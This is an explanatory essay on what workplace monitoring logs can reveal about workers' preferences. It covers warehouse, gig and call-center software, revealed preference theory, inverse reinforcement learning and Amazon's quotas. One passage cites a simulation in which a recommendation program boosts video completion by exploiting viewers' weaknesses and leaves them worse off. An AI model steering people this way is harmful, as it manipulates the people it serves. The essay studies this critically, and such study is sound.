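# Inferring Workers' Preferences from Their Behavior under Algorithmic Management

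## Software-managed work and the idea that choices reveal preferences

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, pace, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers. Researchers first described it on taxi and delivery platforms, and it is now common in warehouses, call centers, banks and offices. The software also records the work, often to the second. Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose, and the makers of AI systems now do something similar. Whether a detailed log of a person's working day is good evidence of what that person wants depends on what else the person could have done.

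A warehouse picker collects goods from shelves to fill orders. Suppose one picker's scanner logs 400 items every hour for a week. She may like working fast because she is good at it and the shift passes sooner. She may want the bonus the company pays at 400. Or 400 may be her quota, and she fears dismissal if she falls short. The log would be the same in each case. If the company removed the bonus, a picker who was working for the money would slow down. If it removed the penalty for missing the quota, a picker who feared dismissal would slow down. Without some change like these, even a year of logs can't show which motive she has.

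### What the software does

Warehouse managers can supervise workers largely through their handheld scanners. Each scan is timestamped, so the system can compute a worker's rate and the gaps between scans. France's data-protection authority investigated Amazon's warehouses and fined the company €32 million. The EDPB's *Employee monitoring*, a summary from the EU's board of data-protection authorities, lists signals that the French authority found unlawful. One flagged an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, and another flagged ten minutes or more without a scan as "idle time". Supervisors could also see the time of every scan and the number of items in the last hour, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a legal commentary on the case. The commentary adds that scanners only partly capture some tasks,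 such as moving bins, checking for errors and training new colleagues. A worker who spends fifteen minutes training a newcomer can therefore appear in the log to be resting. Amazon replied, according to SecurityWeek, that it used idle time to find faults in the supply chain, not to control every movement. The company said it would raise the idle-time threshold to 30 minutes and switch off the speed signal.

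Gig platforms have no shifts and usually no supervisors. A ride-hailing app shows a driver an offer, gives her a few seconds to take it, and logs whether she accepts, declines or lets it lapse. The share she takes is her acceptance rate. Passengers rate her afterwards, and a platform can close, or "deactivate", the account of a driver whose ratings or conduct fall below its standard. *AI Runs the Global Gig Economy. Governments Must Respond* (Lena Simet and Anna Bacciarelli, 2026) describes algorithms that set pay, assign tasks, monitor performance and determine whether people can keep working. On freelance marketplaces such as Taskrabbit and Upwork, the control can be less direct. Workers are in theory free to choose when, where and how much they work, but as Wang (2026) points out in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, search rankings and ratings shape who receives offers,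 and many people stay on for months as invitations stop coming. An empty week in a freelancer's record may mean that she wanted a rest or that no client saw her name. Remote platform work can also involve close monitoring. In a survey by two EU bodies, reported in Eurofound's *Algorithmic control*, three-quarters of participants experienced constant time tracking and half experienced screen surveillance.

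Call centers had software of this kind before most other workplaces. It routes each call to a free agent, displays a script for the agent to follow, and tracks average handle time, the mean time an agent spends on a call and the work that follows it. Supervisors used to judge quality by listening to a sample of calls, but AI can now score all of them, often with sentiment analysis, which estimates the emotional tone of a conversation. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed more than 700 workers in November 2025 and found that 81.3 percent of agents in British telecoms and finance call centers had their voices recorded constantly. Union representatives at eight centers told them that sentiment-related scores could change the variable part of pay by up to 40 percent. Some workers had seen their scores drop without explanation. An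 agent may sound cheerful on every call because they are cheerful or because they guess that the scoring program rewards it.

### How common it is

The broadest comparison comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. Its report *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) draws on a survey of mid-level managers at more than 6,000 firms in the United States, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Japan. The survey covered 15 uses of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. According to the OECD's summary, 90 percent of American firms had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 percent in the four European countries and 40 percent in Japan.

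Those totals don't show most of the difference. According to the OECD's *AI and work*, more than three-quarters of American managers reported ten or more of the 15 uses, while European firms typically had three to five. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026), a news report on the survey, gives the shares for individual uses, and the gap is widest for uses involving pay and discipline.

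| Use of software | US firms | Firms in the four European countries |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the 15 uses | 90% | 79% |
| Any tool to evaluate workers | 90% | 35% |
| Tracking the speed of work | 72% | 15% |
| Monitoring the content or tone of conversations | 55% | 6% |
| Rewarding good performance | 83% | 13% |
| Sanctioning poor performance | 67% | 4% |

According to Stan, the OECD attributes the more than sixteenfold gap in the last row to regulation. The gap does not show that American workers like automated discipline more. A picker in Ohio and a picker in Lyon could have the same preferences and still leave different records, because one works under a penalty that the other does not face.

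These figures include little about opting out. None of the 15 uses concerns a worker's power to refuse, and the safeguards counted in the OECD summary are risk assessments, audits, guidelines, ethics officers, complaint channels and consultation. Sixty-three percent of firms claim to consult, but TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, objects in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) that firms mostly consult managers. Mateescu observes in *Challenging Worker Datafication* that in the United States an employment contract in effect stands in for consent to data collection. California lets employees of large businesses opt out of the sale of their data to third parties, but this does not stop their employers from monitoring them.

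Surveys of workers give lower numbers than surveys of firms. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (October 2026) uses a 2024 survey and finds that a computer program monitors the performance of 19 percent of EU employees, allocates tasks for 18 percent and sets working hours for 10 percent. The difference is partly due to definitions. The OECD counts a firm with a scheduling program as an adopter even if the program affects few of its staff, and it attributes its high totals to the breadth of its definition. Another employer survey, also from October 2026, gave results in between. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) reports that 42 percent of the small, medium-sized and mid-cap EU companies in that survey use AI or algorithmic management, and that 36 percent named performance monitoring among their applications.

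One finding in the Eurofound study is quoted less than the totals but matters more for inferring preferences from logs. Employees under algorithmic management report that performance targets and machines play a greater role in determining how quickly they work. Similarly, the OECD found that among workers who said AI collected data about them, 62 percent in finance and 56 percent in manufacturing felt more pressure to perform because of it. These are self-reports, and the Eurofound comparison cannot rule out that employers install such software where work was already fast. But if the workers are right, recording their work changes the pace that appears in the logs.

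### From choices to preferences

The idea that choices reveal preferences can be traced fairly precisely to 1938, when the American economist Paul Samuelson published *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*. Earlier economists had based the theory of demand on utility, an inner satisfaction that nobody could observe. Samuelson set out to rebuild the theory without it, using prices, incomes and purchases, which are observable. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she has, in the vocabulary Samuelson later adopted, revealed a preference for A over B. He also required her choices to be consistent: after revealing that preference, she must never buy B when she could have afforded A. This rule is now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, and from it he derived most of the standard results about demand. A revealed preference is therefore one that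 an observer infers from what a person chose from the available options, whereas a stated preference is one that the person reports.

The inference depends on her having been able to afford B. In a shop, the observer can check this against the prices and her budget. In the warehouse, the observer would need to know what the picker would have had to endure or give up to work at 350 items an hour, which a scanner log does not record.

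Economists use the term choice set for the options a person could actually take, with the consequences attached to each. If a picker's employer enforces a quota of 400, her choice set includes "work at 350 and receive a warning" or "work at 350 and perhaps lose the job by spring", but not simply "work at 350". She chooses based on the consequences she expects, and workers may expect worse than employers intend. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, which covers 14 countries, found that workers' concerns about job security remain substantial even though most employers do not foresee AI-related cuts in the near future. An observer who knows exactly what the company's dismissal policy is could therefore still be wrong about the picker's choice set.

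She can also quit, and the value of quitting depends on her outside option, the best she could get by leaving, which may be unemployment. Suppose she earns $20 an hour at the warehouse and the only other job available to her is in a shop that pays $15 with irregular shifts. Her reservation wage is the lowest pay at which she would take a given job or work a given hour. For the warehouse job, it might be $16. If the shop raised its pay to $19, her reservation wage for the warehouse would rise too, even though her feelings about warehouse work had not changed. Employers have an interest in finding this number. Mateescu, drawing on the legal scholar Veena Dubal, describes gig companies such as Uber experimenting with paying each worker as little as that worker will tolerate, which is in effect a search for individual reservation wages. A driver may accept very low fares simply because rent is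 due soon.

Willingness to pay for a feature of a job is the share of wages a worker would give up to gain or avoid it. If the picker would accept $19 instead of $20 to avoid the idle-time log, her willingness to pay is 5 percent. The measure makes it easy to compare very different complaints, but it also depends on how much money a worker can spare. A worker with no savings may hate the log as much as a colleague does but offer half as much to avoid it.

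Preference learning applies the same reasoning in software, using methods that let an AI system estimate what people want from their choices, ratings or actions. A scheduling program that gives the picker more high-volume shifts because she has always kept up on them has inferred a preference in Samuelson's manner, but without the information on alternatives that his argument requires. Making such an inference formally requires an explicit assumption about how people choose.

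### Choice and welfare

Even if workers had a complete set of options, their choices would not always show what is best for them. The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made the best-known argument for this in *Rational Fools* (1977), which distinguished two ways that concern for others affects decisions. In sympathy, another person's suffering makes you feel worse, so helping them also serves your own welfare. In commitment, you do what you think is right even though you expect to be worse off than if you had chosen another available option. If commitment exists, people sometimes choose what is worse for them, freely and with full information. Sen thought commitment mattered particularly for work because he doubted that any organization could run on personal gain alone. A picker would be acting from commitment if she kept up 400 an hour so that her slower colleagues would not have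 to make up the difference.

Sen's wider complaint was that economists used a single ranking of options to describe what a person does, represent her interests and express her view of what ought to happen, when there is no reason one ranking should do all three. A defender of Samuelson can answer that the theory was never meant to do so much. On a strict reading, "preferred" is only a name for a consistent pattern of choice, which is useful for predicting what the shopper will buy next but not for judging whether the purchase does her good. That reply works, but it gives up what makes revealed preference attractive to an employer or an AI developer, who would like to say that a system gives people what they want, because the strict reading supports only the claim that the system predicts what they will do.

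This leaves three separate questions about the picker. The easiest is what she chose, which was to pick 400 items an hour under the terms in force that week. The log is good evidence of this, except that it misses work that is never scanned.

When most people ask what workers want, they mean what a worker would choose if she had other options, such as no quota, a smaller bonus or a better job nearby. Because she did not face those options, a researcher could answer the question by changing the terms and observing what she does, by finding a place where the terms changed for some other reason, or by asking her.

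What is good for her is a further question, and evidence from outside the log matters most in answering it. In an American survey by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024), workers under more intensive productivity monitoring reported more anxiety, more pressure to work faster than they felt was healthy or safe, and more injuries in the past year. These are correlations, though they held after statistical adjustment. Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026) cites a 2023 union survey in which 51 percent of responding Amazon employees said that the company's monitoring had harmed their physical health and 57 percent said it had harmed their mental health, though people with a grievance may be more likely to answer a union's questions. Even with better options, a worker might not choose what is good for her. A picker with no quota might still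 choose 400 for the bonus and ruin her back. Another might choose it without complaint because she has stopped wanting a slower job after never having the chance of one (philosophers call this an adaptive preference).

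## How a preference is computed from behavior, and what a threat of dismissal does to the result

To get from a log to a preference, an observer needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one allows for some inconsistency: people mostly take the option they value more, and they slip more often when two options are close. Let F be the utility, or value, that the warehouse picker attaches to working fast, and S the utility she attaches to working slowly. The probability that she works fast is then

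P(fast) = e^F / (e^F + e^S)

where e is the constant 2.718. If F equals S, she works fast half the time. If F is larger by 1, she works fast 73 percent of the time, and if it is larger by 3, 95 percent. Only the gap between the two utilities matters. An observer with a log runs the formula backwards, because the gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds: ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1.

### One formula in two fields

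Economists call this the logit model. Daniel McFadden gave it its standard justification in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1974). He split the utility of each option into a part the observer can measure, such as the price of a bus ticket, and a part the observer can't, such as a commuter's bad knee. If the unmeasured parts are drawn independently from one particular bell-like distribution, the exponential formula follows exactly. Economists have since used this family of models, called discrete-choice models, to study how people choose commutes, homes and jobs.

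Computer scientists reached the same formula through inverse reinforcement learning, which means estimating the reward a person is pursuing from a record of that person's actions. Many rewards fit the same record. A reward of zero for everything fits any record, since a person who cares about nothing has no reason to act differently. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed a way to choose among the candidates. A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), explains it with a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. The model's predicted trips must add up to the same totals. Many sets of trips would do so, including one in which the driver avoids the interstate all month and then circles on it for 136 miles. The researchers therefore choose the most evenly spread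 set of predictions that still matches the totals, which is the one with maximum entropy. Under that rule, the probability of a route is proportional to e raised to the route's total reward, which is McFadden's formula with whole routes as the options.

For McFadden, the randomness stands for what the observer failed to measure, while in inverse reinforcement learning it usually stands for the person's imperfect choices. Neither account covers a threat of dismissal that the observer has overlooked, because the threat pushes the picker toward fast work every time, so its effect does not average out.

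### Taxi drivers and van drivers

Workers supplied some of the first large datasets for these methods. Ziebart and colleagues used GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They divided the records into about 13,000 trips and laid them over a map of more than 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns, and used an algorithm to estimate how strongly the drivers avoided each one. On trips not used to fit the model, its predicted routes overlapped with the real ones for 79 percent of the distance, compared with 72 percent for predictions that drivers would take the fastest route.

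Ziebart and colleagues chose cab drivers because these drivers know the alternatives, which makes their choices more informative than a tourist's. They say their method models "the reasons for actions rather than the actions themselves", but the accuracy figures can't establish that. As they point out in their technical paper, a model that matches the drivers' totals will do as well as the drivers by the drivers' own standard, whatever reward the drivers were pursuing. All 22 counts describe roads, so if a dispatcher had told the drivers to stay off a certain kind of road, the algorithm would have recorded a dislike of such roads. A motorist following its recommendations would then avoid them too, even without a dispatcher's orders.

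Amazon sought similar knowledge from its van drivers, who often departed from the routes its software planned. On March 15, 2021, the company opened a competition to build models whose routes would reflect what *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*, a paper on the data, calls the "tacit knowledge" of seasoned drivers. The data cover 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers completed in 2018 in five American metropolitan areas, according to the paper's page (2022) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which supported the competition. Competitors trained their models on 6,112 of these routes, and the organizers kept 3,072 for evaluation. For each route, according to the University of Waterloo's *Amazon Challenge Data*, the files give travel times, the location of each stop, delivery windows, package sizes and the order in which the driver made the stops. Waterloo's description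 does not include what a driver faced for finishing late. A model can predict that a driver will leave an apartment block until last without identifying whether she does so because she knows its loading bay is full all morning or because she wants to get her count of deliveries up before a supervisor looks.

### The picker's choice in numbers

Suppose the picker works either fast or slowly each month. Fast work reduces her comfort by 1 unit. Slow work doesn't reduce her comfort, but it adds 9 percentage points to her chance of dismissal, and losing the job would be as bad for her as losing 20 units of comfort. The utility of fast work is −1, and that of slow work is −1.8, which is 9 percent of −20. The utility of fast work is higher by 0.8, so she works fast 69 percent of the time.

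An observer who ignores the threat of dismissal computes ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.8 from the 69 percent and concludes that she has a taste for speed worth 0.8 units. Her actual taste is −1, so the observer has the sign wrong, and more months of data would only increase the observer's confidence in the error.

| The picker's situation | Fast minus slow | Share of months worked fast | Taste for speed if the observer omits dismissal | Actual taste |
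|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow work adds 9 points of risk; job loss costs 20 | +0.8 | 69% | +0.8 | −1 |
| Slow work adds 9 points of risk; job loss costs 5 | −0.55 | 37% | −0.55 | −1 |
| Employer suspends discipline | −1 | 27% | −1 | −1 |

The second row could describe a colleague who dislikes speed just as much but could easily get a similar job across town. An observer comparing the two logs would conclude that the first picker enjoys fast work and the second doesn't, although they differ only in how badly they need the job. Across a workforce, this error makes the people with the worst outside options look the happiest with the pace. A scheduling program that assigned the fastest shifts to workers who seemed to like them would therefore assign them to the people least able to refuse.

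An observer who believed the first picker's taste was +0.8 would also wrongly expect her to keep working fast 69 percent of the time after the employer suspended discipline, when her rate would drop to 27 percent.

These figures assume that the level of noise is known and fixed. The full formula multiplies every utility by a sensitivity, usually written β, which is low for a person who chooses almost at random and high for one who nearly always takes the better option. The example sets β at 1. Suppose an observer accounts for the threat of dismissal and correctly values it at 1.8 units, but thinks the picker's choices are much noisier than they are and so sets β at 0.4. The observer then interprets the same log as a gap of 2 units (0.8 divided by 0.4), subtracts 1.8 for the threat, and infers a taste for speed of +0.2, which again has the wrong sign. The noise may also differ between regimes,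 since a picker who could lose her job might think harder about her pace than one who couldn't.

### What one set of rules can reveal

Identification is the question of whether unlimited data could single out one explanation among several. Under a single disciplinary regime, the picker's log yields only one number, 0.8, which is the sum of her taste for fast work and the threat attached to slow work. That sum could come from a taste of −1 and a threat of 1.8, a taste of 0.8 and no threat, or a taste of −3 and a threat of 3.8.

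A known change in the threat can separate the picker's taste from the effect of the threat. When the employer suspends discipline, her share of fast months falls to 27 percent, which corresponds to a gap of −1. That gap reflects only her taste, and the 1.8 by which it fell was the effect of the threat. A partial change would also work. If the employer halved the added risk to 4.5 points, she would work fast about 48 percent of the time, for a gap of −0.1. Since halving the risk would lower the gap by 0.9, removing the rest should lower it by another 0.9, to −1.

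This works only if the picker believes the suspension is real and nothing else that affects her pace changes at the same time. A picker who suspects that half the risk of dismissal remains will also work fast 48 percent of the time, and the observer will conclude that she hardly minds working fast. An employer that suspends discipline in an emergency, as Amazon once did, may be changing many other things in the same week.

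If the threat of dismissal is suspended and workers believe the suspension is real, an observer can infer their tastes without knowing how large the threat was. Suppose slow work adds 2 points to a picker's risk of dismissal, but she thinks it adds 9. An observer who uses the company's figure of 2 will subtract a threat of 0.4 from 0.8 and find a taste of +0.4. Watching her during the suspension will instead show a taste of −1, without requiring either figure.

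Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, computer scientists at Oxford, worked out this kind of ambiguity in general in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They proved that two rewards rank all possible ways of behaving identically, in a given environment, exactly when three operations can turn one into the other. The first multiplies everything by a positive constant. The second shifts reward between earlier and later moments so that the shifts cancel out. The third moves reward among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the expected value the same. The picker's case is an example of the third. Slow work is worth 0 to her in itself, but it adds a 9 percent chance of an outcome worth −20, so its expected value is −1.8. Another picker might not mind dismissal at all but find slow work so dull that it is always worth −1.8 to her. Their logs would look the same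 unless the 9 percent changed.

It follows, as Skalse and Abate also proved, that none of the standard models can guarantee that a reward learned under one set of consequences will recommend the right behavior under another, even if the model of how people choose is correct. In theory, as in the warehouse, the remedy is to use information from several environments. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 how such information can reduce the ambiguity.

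### Separating what people want from how they err

So far we have assumed that the picker is reasonably rational. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann asked what an observer can learn without that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). In their setup, a person has a reward and a "planner", which turns the reward into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the actions. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward is compatible with any behavior, because for any behavior there is a planner that produces it regardless of the reward. For example, a picker who works fast might love slow work but have a planner that produces fast work whatever she loves.

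Three absurd explanations therefore fit every log perfectly. The first is that the picker wanted nothing and her planner output the actions she took. The second is that she was perfectly rational and wanted to take exactly those actions, each for its own sake. The third is that she was perfectly irrational and wanted to avoid every one of them.

The paper's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation, which is how scientists usually dismiss explanations like these, doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that already contains the behavior needs only a few more lines to produce any of the three absurd explanations, so each is about as short as an explanation of that behavior can be. They conjecture, with an informal argument, that a realistic account of the picker would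 be longer, because it would have to include how strongly she overweights rare dangers, how far ahead she plans, how tired she gets and much else. They prove, for any reasonable programming language, that reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a picker who dislikes speed and chooses sensibly from one who loves speed and reliably chooses against her own wishes.

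Observing people in more settings may not help either. When the employer suspends discipline, the self-defeating picker slows down too, because she now does what she likes less. The inference that her taste is −1 depends on the assumption that people tend to do what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, since no observation can supply them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare them to the labels on training data, because an algorithm can't learn values from behavior alone and someone must label at least a few cases.

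Hardly anyone will object to assuming that pickers don't systematically choose what they hate, but more ordinary cases are disputed. Suppose a picker skips her breaks all December to earn a bonus. One observer says she values the money more than rest, and another says she underestimates the harm to her back. Or suppose she keeps up a punishing pace although no one at her site has lost a job over the quota in years. She may be misjudging the risk, or she may know something about her supervisor that the dismissal records omit. A company and a union could agree on every entry in the log and still disagree about which choices reflect preferences and which are mistakes.

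Gorman and Armstrong also simulated the consequences of this difference. In their model, a viewer's chance of finishing a video depends partly on whether it suits her preferences and partly on tricks, such as cliffhangers, that exploit her weaknesses. When a recommendation program used both, viewers finished about 77 percent of its videos and were left worse off than if they had done something else. When a program chose videos by preference alone, viewers finished about 46 percent and were left better off. They built this conflict into the simulation, so the figures don't indicate how common it is, but they do show that a program can predict and steer behavior well while leaving people worse off.

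### What happens when the model of behavior is wrong

In practice, researchers assume a specific model, often the exponential one, and hope that people's behavior is close enough to it. Skalse and Abate have studied how close it needs to be, and the answer depends on which part of the model is wrong.

Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that an observer who uses the exponential formula with the wrong noise level, β, but has everything else right will still correctly rank all ways of behaving, because the error multiplies every inferred utility by the same factor. No other single error in the exponential model is sure to preserve the ranking. The observer who set β at 0.4 got the sign wrong because the value of the threat came from outside the log and so wasn't scaled with the inferred utilities.

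An error about consequences is much more serious. Every such model includes a transition function, which describes what each action leads to. Skalse and Abate proved that for nearly all natural models of behavior, if the transition function is wrong, the inferred reward is no longer guaranteed to have even the same best actions as the true one. An observer who leaves out dismissal makes this kind of error by assuming that a slow month leads to another month in the same job. The observer may also be wrong about how much the picker cares about the future, and the same theorem covers that error.

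The 2022 result treats an inferred reward as either right or wrong, so it left open whether small errors in the model of behavior do only small damage. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead measures the distance between two rewards, which is zero when they rank all ways of behaving identically. Its analysis suggests that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. These theorems show what can go wrong for some possible person, not what usually does. The experimental evidence is more encouraging. In tests by Chan and colleagues, which Skalse and Abate cite, wrong models of behavior did produce large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

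They also cite work by Freedman and colleagues on observers who are mistaken about the available options, a mistake that can be catastrophic. The picker's observer makes the same mistake by assuming that she could have worked slowly and been sure of keeping her job. Improving that model requires facts about the workplace that better psychology won't supply, such as who lost a job, why, and what the other workers believed about it.

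### Learning the rule instead of the taste

A newer group of methods looks for the constraint directly. Instead of asking which reward would explain what a person did, an algorithm takes the reward as given and asks what the person must have been forbidden to do. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built on the maximum-entropy model of the taxi study. Their procedure has five steps:

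1. Start from a known reward, such as "shorter paths are better", and compute how often an unconstrained person would take each path.
2. List the places, actions and features of the environment that a rule might forbid.
3. Discard any candidate rule that even one of the observed people broke.
4. From the rest, adopt the rule that excludes the largest share of what an unconstrained person would have done.
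5. Recompute the expected paths under that rule, and repeat until another rule would barely improve the match with the observed paths.

The reasoning is that if most people would cut across a lawn and nobody does, there is probably a fence. Scobee and Sastry tested this on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They first learned the reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty, then gave the algorithm only the paths around the obstacle. It inferred that something blocked the middle of the room, but also marked three clear spots as blocked.

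For the picker, this procedure can give the right answer where ordinary inverse reinforcement learning gives the wrong one. Suppose the warehouse once had no quota, and she worked slowly in 73 percent of months. Then the company introduced a quota so strict that nobody worked slowly again. Because the slow months it predicted no longer occurred, the algorithm would infer that slow work was now forbidden and leave her taste for speed at −1. But it needs the record from before the quota, just as Scobee and Sastry needed the empty room, and a warehouse that opened with a quota has none. It also needs perfect compliance, because a single slow month makes it discard the rule, and the picker in the worked example still works slowly in 31 percent of months.

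Other methods use soft constraints, which limit the average amount of some cost and tolerate occasional violations. They suit a workplace where warnings come before dismissal. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) set out the mathematics, in which a person under a soft constraint behaves as if each costly action subtracted a penalty from the reward. The observer can therefore again infer only the sum of the worker's taste and the threat. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behavior, and they note that algorithms in this field avoid the problem by assuming that the reward is observable. That assumption is reasonable for a robot whose task is to reach a door by the shortest path, but the picker's reward is what the observer is trying to infer.

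In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2024), Lindner, Chen and colleagues dropped this assumption by observing many people who want different things but obey the same rules. For example, one driver wants to turn left and another right, but neither hits the car in front. If two ways of driving both stay within the limits on average, so does any mixture of the two. The algorithm therefore treats every mixture of the observed behaviors as safe and avoids everything else. The researchers proved that nobody can guarantee that a larger set is safe without further assumptions. They also proved that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can't guarantee safety, because in some settings, at least one of the best courses of action under every reward it could infer breaks the limits.

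This method seems well suited to warehouses, where pickers have different tastes but share a quota. If a hundred pickers all meet a quota of 400 items an hour, with averages ranging from 400 to 460, the algorithm would accept any average in that range and avoid 350. This accurately describes what the company permits. But a scheduling program that used the result to decide which shifts suit people would exclude a pace that many of the pickers might have chosen for themselves.

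In the most recent work, *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) use records of expert behavior to learn how a system responds to actions, then generate nearby alternatives that would have earned more reward. Because the expert took none of these alternatives, the algorithm treats them as probably forbidden. In simulated robot-control tasks, this produced safer behavior from less data than earlier methods that also learn from fixed records. The main version again assumes that the reward is known, so for a worker the result would depend heavily on what the observer assumed she wanted. For example, a picker might hold steady at 400 items an hour. If the observer assumes that she wants comfort, she would be better off working more slowly, so 400 looks like a minimum that someone set. If the observer assumes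 instead that she wants to pick as many items as possible, 400 looks like a maximum, perhaps a safety limit, because she never goes faster.

These methods come from robotics and autonomous driving, where a constraint is usually worth learning. Lindner and colleagues say their method captures desirable driving behavior, and they count the transfer of learned constraints to new tasks as a strength. Zhang and colleagues mention warehouse operations as a setting where autonomous systems must respect constraints. A quota is a constraint in the mathematical sense, but the employer imposed it on the worker giving the demonstration. A robot or scheduling program that learned the quota from her and applied it to new tasks would be enforcing the employer's rule, and might present it as expert knowledge. To learn what she wants, an observer would have to estimate the constraint in order to subtract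 its effect on her behavior.

The mathematics allows either use, and neither the log nor knowing who imposed a rule is enough to determine which one is right. Many drivers keep their distance partly because of fines but would keep it without them. A picker might want to keep a limit on how much she may lift even if nobody enforced it, but drop the quota as soon as enforcement stopped.

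## Warehouses: what working pace shows when missing a quota can cost the job

Amazon has more than 740,000 workers in over 1,000 American warehouses. The most detailed public account of what happens to those who work slowly is *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), which the majority staff of the Senate's health and labor (HELP) committee wrote for its chairman, Bernie Sanders, after an 18-month investigation. They conducted 135 interviews and obtained 285 documents from the company, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid staff. In its reply, Amazon objects that the interviewees make up about 0.02 percent of its workforce. The bigger problem is that these workers came forward themselves, so their accounts are better evidence of what the rules are than of how most workers feel about them.

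### How Amazon sets and enforces a rate

Managers track three measures. A worker's rate is the number of tasks she completes per hour. Workers in warehouses with robots told the committee that they had to pick as many as 450 items an hour or shelve as many as 350. Those who feed a machine that seals small packages reported a rate of 600, or one every six seconds. "Takt time" is the number of seconds between scans. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less over his whole shift, including time spent stretching, using the restroom or dealing with a broken machine. "Unknown idle time" is time when a worker is logged off or inactive without a reason the company accepts.

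Each week Amazon ranks the rates of people doing the same job at the same site, and the slowest 5 percent may receive a warning. Repeated warnings lead to dismissal, though Amazon told the committee that this rarely happens. In 2020, automatic warnings went only to workers in the bottom 5 percent whose rate was also no more than half the expected one. The committee could not establish whether that condition still applies. If it does, a picker whose expected rate is 350 is safe from an automatic warning at 200. Otherwise the slowest 5 percent are at risk each week no matter how fast everyone works, and a picker can protect herself only by outpacing a colleague.

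Warehouses can also discipline workers for idle time, separately from missed quotas. In December 2023, a worker at a million-square-foot warehouse said that 48 minutes of idle time had gone to several trips to the restroom. The manager excused 14 minutes and issued a written warning for the other 34.

Amazon has changed its rules on idle time. In 2020, it started counting "time off task" once five minutes passed between scans, but by 2024 it did so only after an hour of idle time in a shift. Under a warning template from Amazon (2023), managers subtracted 12 minutes for team meetings and 17 for each paid break, and could treat the rest as a breach of the rule against "wasting time". So a ten-minute gap between scans could have different consequences in different years.

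Amazon denies having fixed quotas. It says it bases its expectations on what the team at each site achieves in a given week, adjusted for the season, so that it asks only for what "the vast majority of them are showing us is doable". This is itself an inference from behavior, and it shows only that the pace is possible. The warnings already affect the team's pace. If everyone sped up to stay out of the bottom 5 percent, the faster pace would also count as doable, even if nobody liked it.

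Whether such a system counts as a quota has legal consequences. By December 2024, four states, including California and New York, required warehouse employers to tell workers about any quota and the penalties for missing it. California fined Amazon $5.9 million under its law in June 2024, according to O'Donovan and Gurley's Washington Post article *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*. A federal bill that the committee endorsed would go further, requiring employers to describe in writing how they set and monitor each quota and banning quotas that keep workers from using the restroom or following safety rules.

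An observer can learn the official consequences of working slowly from these disclosures, but not how often managers dismiss people or what workers believe about the risk. Some Amazon workers can see their rate on a screen all day, while others learn days or weeks later that they fell behind. One worker spoke of an "existential dread about rate when you don't know what it is". Suppose a new law required Amazon to show such workers that the risk of dismissal was smaller than they feared, and they slowed down. Because only their beliefs would have changed, the drop in pace would measure how much of their earlier speed came from exaggerated fear.

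### Project Soteria and the suspension of discipline

Amazon has carried out something close to the test that would separate pickers' preference for working fast from their fear of dismissal. In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, it stopped issuing automatic warnings for slow work and for errors. It also gave workers unlimited unpaid time off until May 1. Injury rates at its warehouses fell 40 percent below their 2019 level, and the company began an internal study, Project Soteria, to find out why. The team analyzed more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks and estimated how much each of 42 variables, such as staffing, customer demand and disciplinary warnings, had contributed.

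The team concluded that both policies had reduced injuries. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after her first warning for slowness, which the team attributed to "stress and fear of being terminated". For an average full-time employee, the likelihood of a reported injury fell by 15 percent with every 15 extra hours of flexible time off. Both results have other possible explanations. Some of the workers who were warned may have been slow because they were already in pain, and a picker with a sore back and unpaid time off left may go home without reporting an injury.

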